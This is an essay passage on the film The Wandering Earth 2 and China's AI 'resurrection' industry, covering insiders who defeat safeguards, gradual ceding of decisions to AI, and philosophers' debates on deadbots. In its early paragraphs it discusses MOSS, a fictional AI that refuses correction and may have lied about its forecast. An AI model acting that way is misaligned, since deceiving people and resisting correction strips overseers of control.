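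Tu's case shows how people can cause safeguards to fail. The UEG has banned digital life and posted guards, but Tu helped build the 550 series and is an assessor at the interview. He knows the machine and, as a grieving father, has a reason to use it for something forbidden. His superiors had already bent the rules for him on the Moon. He isn't trying to free MOSS or harm anyone, so a security plan that looks only for enemies would miss him.

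The film also shows people handing over control in a slower, more ordinary way that doesn't require a machine to become self-aware. During the fourteen years of automated construction, Zhou Zhezhi remarks, "Sooner or later, we will be replaced by these things." Liu Cixin, who produced the film, described a similar process at a forum in March 2026, speaking about real AI rather than MOSS. He said that people first give AI repetitive and fairly unimportant work and powers, then AI may gradually move into more important decisions, and in the end it may take over a large part of them.

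For that reason the awakening is the least helpful part of the parable. A program with no experiences could carry out the Helios plan, and a conscious one could be kind, yet the awakening suggests that self-awareness is what makes a computer dangerous. Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, argues that science fiction films win AI publicity and support but misrepresent how it works, leaving the public with needless hopes or needless panic. His complaint applies to a story in which uploading a little girl turns a computer against humanity. Not all worry about AI is needless, though, since the problems of goals and correction remain without the awakening.

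MOSS's knowledge of the future is a bigger problem, because it changes the meaning of the first film. In the 2019 film, MOSS seemed to make a confident forecast, get it wrong and refuse to let anyone correct it, which is a way real systems can fail. The prequel suggests that MOSS may have known all along that the Earth would survive Jupiter, in which case its forecast was a lie or a test. A computer that knows the future is of little help to people who build real AI systems, because they have to decide how far to trust a machine that might be mistaken.

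## How Yaya's story is discussed in China

Tu's copy of his daughter has a rough counterpart in real life. Chinese companies were already selling imitations of dead relatives in the year the film came out, and people soon compared them with Yaya. Viewers also argued about whether the film-makers approve of digital life.

### The argument over uploading

Some viewers rewatched the film to look for hidden details. One blogger noticed that Yaya wears the same sweater before and after her death, but its embroidered rabbits smile while she is alive and frown in the digital world. RADII's *Liu Cixin Reviews New Film Adaption of His ‘The Wandering Earth’* quotes the blogger's conclusion: "This implies that digital life is not feasible."

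Someone on the crew probably made the rabbits frown on purpose, so the frowns are decent evidence of the film-makers' attitude. But they are odd evidence that digital life cannot work, because if they mean that Yaya is unhappy, then she is conscious, and the upload has succeeded at the hardest part. The frowns fit better with the view that uploading her was unkind.

The RADII article includes no viewer who sides with digital life, and it calls the film's violent supporters of digital life terrorists. Still, the plot gives them a case, because the engines were supposed to save more people and the underground cities hold only half of humanity. A viewer could fairly ask why a lottery is better than a server with room for everyone. The best answer is that the people on the server might not be the same people who were uploaded.

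Liu Cixin did not take a side on digital life when he talked about the film on state television on 5 February 2023. He had seen it twice and said that it "looks like a historical documentary". His one complaint was about the space elevator, which takes off with four rockets although a space elevator is meant to do without them. When Guo Fan talked in 2026 about rewriting the next film, he didn't say whether digital life is a good idea either.

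Several of the longer readings come from academics outside China. Marina Zhang, at the University of Technology Sydney, describes a choice between a Chinese-backed plan to move the Earth with its people and an American-backed plan to connect human brains to AI networks. She takes the outcome to show that Liu believes civilisation doesn't exist without humanity. But Liu told the same interviewer that the film is "very different from my story" and entirely the work of its creators, so the choice is better evidence of what Guo and his co-writers think than of what Liu thinks.

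Zhang also admires Tu as a father who disobeys an authoritarian order. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her reading, because that order is the ban on digital life, which she treats as the humane decision. Perhaps many viewers feel the same way, agreeing with the ban but hoping Tu gets away with breaking it.

In *What can a science fiction blockbuster teach us about China's worldview?*, Leigh Jenco, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, sees the engines as a commitment to home and place. Jenco notes that the 2,500-year voyage would last about as long as the time since Confucius. In Jenco's reading, the film's message is that there is a single right answer and virtuous leaders such as Zhou Zhezhi already know it, so everyone else only has to listen.

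Jenco calls Tu Hengyu the key antagonist, translates his name as "scheming for an eternal universe", and says he wrecks several attempts to move the Earth so that he can get better computers. This is too harsh, since in 2044 Tu gives up his own computer to let the engine test go ahead. Jenco's point about the film's single right answer, moving the Earth, is more persuasive. Yaya complicates it, though, because the plan would have failed without her help, and she is a product of digital life, the supposedly wrong answer.

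Ping Zhu is more suspicious of the film's government. Zhuoyi Wang of Hamilton College in New York State summarises Zhu's 2025 article in *Governing Survival, Managing Excess*. Zhu calls the film's world a "disaster empire", where authoritarian rule and capitalist logic work together under the constant threat of catastrophe. In an earlier article on the 2019 film, Zhu argued that the adaptation turned Liu's novella into a family melodrama that strengthens the authority of fathers and the nation-state.

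Applied to Yaya's story, the idea of a disaster empire suggests a political motive for the ban on digital life. Much of the UEG's power comes from handing out places underground, which people living on a server would not need. But digital life would hardly free people from such a government. Whoever ran the server could switch them off, and would therefore have more control over them than a lottery for underground places gives.

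### Buying an imitation of the dead

Sixth Tone's *Mourning 2.0*, a 2023 news article, begins with Tu's "quest to create an immortal digital copy of his daughter" and then turns to real companies that sell what is called AI resurrection (AI复活) in Chinese. This means using AI to imitate a dead person's face, voice or conversation. A program that converses like a particular dead person is called a deadbot. Zhang Zewei, the founder of one of these companies, Super Brain, says it began with a request from a father whose son had died in a car accident.

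The musician Tino Bao (包小柏) is the closest real counterpart to Tu. His daughter, Bao Rong, died in about 2021, and he and his wife hardly spoke for over half a year. According to The World of Chinese's *What Booming AI Revival Services Mean for China’s Relationship to Death* (2024), he studied for a doctorate in AI and spent years using generative AI to build a digital version of her. It can chat with her parents in real time, and the family celebrated his wife's birthday with it in January 2024. Bao said on a talk show that he keeps his hair long because it used to touch his daughter when they bumped foreheads every morning and night. The article doesn't give the project's cost, but notes that ordinary customers cannot pay a team to study a voice.

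Seakoo Wu wants to go further and build a replica of his dead son that would think and speak like him and live in virtual reality. Xuanmo, his only child, died of a stroke at 22 while studying in Britain. Matthew Walsh, reporting for the news agency AFP in December 2023, describes Wu placing his phone on the gravestone and playing a message that Xuanmo never recorded, in a slightly robotic version of his voice. Wu had paid firms thousands of dollars to clone his son's face and voice, but the results were rudimentary. He was also assembling a large database about Xuanmo to build the replica from.

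Most customers buy something much simpler. Super Brain had filled over 400 orders when Sixth Tone wrote about it, and more than 1,000 by April 2024, according to the magazine 新民周刊 (*Xinmin Weekly*). One seller told the magazine that most of his customers were women in their thirties in large cities, including mothers who had lost a child to cancer. Prices varied widely in 2023 and 2024.

| Product | Price in yuan | Reported by |
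|---|---|---|
| Cheapest imitation from a photo and a recording | 9.9 | 新民周刊 |
| Talking video of up to 30 seconds | 199 | 新民周刊 |
| Copy of a voice from 60 seconds of recordings | 499 | 新民周刊 |
| Avatar that chats by voice or text | 52.1 a month or 521 a year | The World of Chinese |
| Basic Super Brain avatar | 10,000 to 20,000 | Walsh |
| Customised Super Brain chatbot | 50,000 to 100,000 | Sixth Tone |

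The company behind the subscription avatar sold nearly 1,000 in about three months. One subscriber never uploaded any material, because he did not feel ready to meet the person he had lost.

Customers react very differently to the cheap videos. Yu Xiang paid 50 yuan for one of his grandfather, who died in 2010, and planned to show it to his family at Spring Festival. He dropped the plan because only the mouth and jaw moved and the voice was wrong. Zhang Kunyuan, who was 20, paid 30 yuan for a video of her grandmother reading a script that Zhang had written. Her parents had hidden the death from her while she prepared for her college entrance exam, so she had never said goodbye. She said the video gave her hope. Zhang was probably easier to satisfy because she wanted a farewell, while Yu wanted a likeness.

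The business kept growing. China Daily (2025) reported that an app called Lingyu attracted nearly 10,000 users in its first two months, and that several hundred of them signed up for its paid service. The service is called "Digital Life", the film's term for what Yaya is.

### How a deadbot differs from Yaya

The companies build these products from what other people could see and hear of the dead person, such as photographs, voice messages and diaries, whereas Tu starts with a recording of Yaya's mind. Software copies the face and voice, and in the better products a language model generates what the person might have said. None of these products is an upload, because nobody has scanned the person's brain, and there is no good reason to think the result remembers the person's life or feels anything about it.

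Wu told AFP that he could train the replica so that "when he sees me, he knows I'm his father". Yaya needs no such training, because she already knows Tu when he starts her.

However, the film's method may be less different than it sounds. If *The Ignition of Species Being* is right, the film's computer, the 550W, also works out new responses from a partial record, roughly as a deadbot does. The biggest difference is then that the 550W produces someone who is aware of herself, and the film doesn't explain how. The real sellers also have a limit that the 550W seems to lack. One seller could not reproduce a voice that the customer had no recording of and could describe only as hoarse and north-eastern.

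In one of Super Brain's services, a trained therapist talks to the customer live, using the dead person's face and voice. The customer is certainly talking to someone conscious, but that person is not the one who died.

City News Service's *In China, AI brings the dead 'back,' raises questions for the living* (2026) describes a more troubling case, in which an elderly woman talks on a tablet to an AI imitation of her son and asks him to remember to call. Nobody has told her that he died in a car accident a year earlier. Bao and Wu know they are talking to imitations, and Tu knows at least that his daughter's body is dead. This woman has had no chance to mourn, and a better imitation can make the deception last longer.

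### Mourning, dignity and consent

Chinese philosophers have started to ask how people should use deadbots. In *From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice* (2026), Wang Zhenhui of Tsinghua University argues that deadbots belong in mourning and ancestral rites. Wang begins with two Confucian duties to the dead, grief and reverence. People should express their grief fully and then moderate it, and rites help them do both. A deadbot could also help, since hearing a parent's voice brings out grief and a last conversation may ease regret.

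The problem is talking every day to a machine that stands in for the dead. Someone who grieves too much may relive the loss in every conversation, and someone who grieves too little may come to feel that nobody has died. Constant chatting also removes the distance that reverence needs. Wang Zhenhui argues that if a machine can replace the dead person, the mourner loves whatever can play that role and no longer loves the individual who died.

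Wang Zhenhui's solution draws on an ancient rite in which a living person, the *shi* (尸), played the part of the dead and received the offerings. Wooden tablets replaced the *shi* in the Warring States period, and painted portraits became popular from the Tang and Song dynasties. The Song philosopher Cheng Yi objected to portraits because, if a single hair was wrong, the family was making offerings to somebody else. Wang thinks deadbots could be the next step. A family would talk to one on the proper dates, in an ancestral hall or an online version of one. He assumes that spirits exist and can attach themselves to the machine, but he thinks the limits would make sense even without that belief.

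One of his arguments is weak. He opposes treating deadbots as temporary tools, partly because he thinks shutting one down would be like a second death for the dead person. But he also says that a digital copy has no substantial connection with the person it copies. If so, it is hard to see how shutting down the copy could harm the dead person.

His proposal would also be a terrible rule for Yaya if she is conscious. A child who existed only on festival days would hardly be better off than one who existed for two minutes at a time. The limit is reasonable for a deadbot because it loses nothing while it is switched off.

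In *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection*, Huang Jinquan (2026) of Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan is more concerned with dignity and dependence. He points out that a dead person cannot correct a program that puts words in their mouth. Social media posts also record only part of a person's life, so a copy made from them may distort the person it is meant to honour. He thinks companies should treat these digital remains as valuable in themselves, not merely as a source of profit.

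Huang warns that mourners may become dependent on the program and retreat into conversations with it, and that a company could exploit their attachment by slipping in advertisements. He wants consent from the families, as little data as possible, counselling for people at risk and a dignified way to retire a deadbot. He accepts that future technology might upload a mind, but says that current AI resurrection only simulates someone.

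These are mostly warnings about what could happen. Tang Suqin, a psychologist at Shenzhen University who specialises in grief counselling, told Sixth Tone that researchers still need to find out whom the technology helps and whether it does more good than harm. She compares it with an established therapy in which clients speak to an empty chair as if the dead person were sitting there. Zhang Zewei has already turned away one customer, a mother who had attempted suicide after her daughter's death. That was probably wise, but it means the person selling the service decides who is well enough to use it.

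Yang Qingfeng (2024), a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that digital resurrection can imitate the voice and style of the dead but cannot present their lived experience. The program produces language without understanding it and offers the living a form of digital memory. If Yang is right, better imitation won't turn a deadbot into something like Yaya, because it would only make the speech more accurate.

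Neither Wang Zhenhui nor Huang mentions *The Wandering Earth 2*, nor does Yang's abstract. Huang discusses Bao, and Wang Zhenhui uses an episode of the British series *Black Mirror* in which a woman orders a robot copy of her dead boyfriend. Yaya's story has evidently been more useful to journalists introducing the subject than to philosophers arguing about it. This makes sense, since Yaya is interesting mainly because she might be alive, while deadbots raise questions about the people still living.

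The legal disputes have mostly been about permission. In March 2024 strangers posted a video in which an AI version of the actor Qiao Renliang, who died in 2016, said farewell to his family and fans. A hashtag about it drew more than 240 million views. Qiao's father said that nobody had asked the family and that the video had hurt him. The video later disappeared. The family of another dead actor, Godfrey Gao, threatened to sue over similar videos. The Beijing lawyer Wang Xiangpin said at the time that using a person's portrait without permission violates their rights, and that using AI images to trick relatives out of money is fraud. Huang still describes an industry without common standards and calls for laws that spell out what companies must do.

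Asking the family for permission is a sensible rule for celebrities, but it would not have protected Yaya, because her own father copied her. Wu's son, Xuanmo, can't say whether he consents either, and Wu says only that his son "probably would have been willing".

### Rewriting the third film

Wang Hongwei, the script adviser for *The Wandering Earth 3*, said the crew was following changes in AI closely throughout, in the script, the production methods and the film's ideas about AI's future (中国电影报道, *流浪地球3全程跟进AI技术发展*, June 2026).

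Guo Fan was blunter, saying that many of the creative ideas were already out of date because technology in China was developing so fast (China Youth Daily, 1 August 2026). The script had taken two and a half years by then, and he was still changing it. According to the headline, he also said that the film would turn into a documentary if they didn't hurry up, a comparison Liu had meant as praise in 2023.

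Guo was talking about technology in general. *‘Wandering Earth 3’ script keeps being revised amid China’s rapid tech progress* (Jiang, 2026) gives reusable rockets, nuclear fusion and asteroid defence as examples. So there is little reason to say that deadbots forced him to rewrite Yaya's story, though they have made it look less futuristic. In 2023 Tu's copy of his daughter was plainly science fiction, but within a year a bereaved father could subscribe to a crude imitation for 52.1 yuan a month.

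In November the actor Yang Haoyu said that the writers had thrown out and reworked the script of *The Wandering Earth 3* several times, and that he did not yet know which of its two parts he would appear in, according to 中国电影报道's *杨皓宇谈流浪地球3分上下部，剧本多次推翻打磨* (2026). The first part is still due on 6 February 2027, and 都市现场's *《流浪地球3》想看人数突破40万* (2026) lists Andy Lau, who plays Tu, among the returning cast. Since Tu drowned in Beijing, Lau will presumably play a digital life, unless he appears only in flashbacks.
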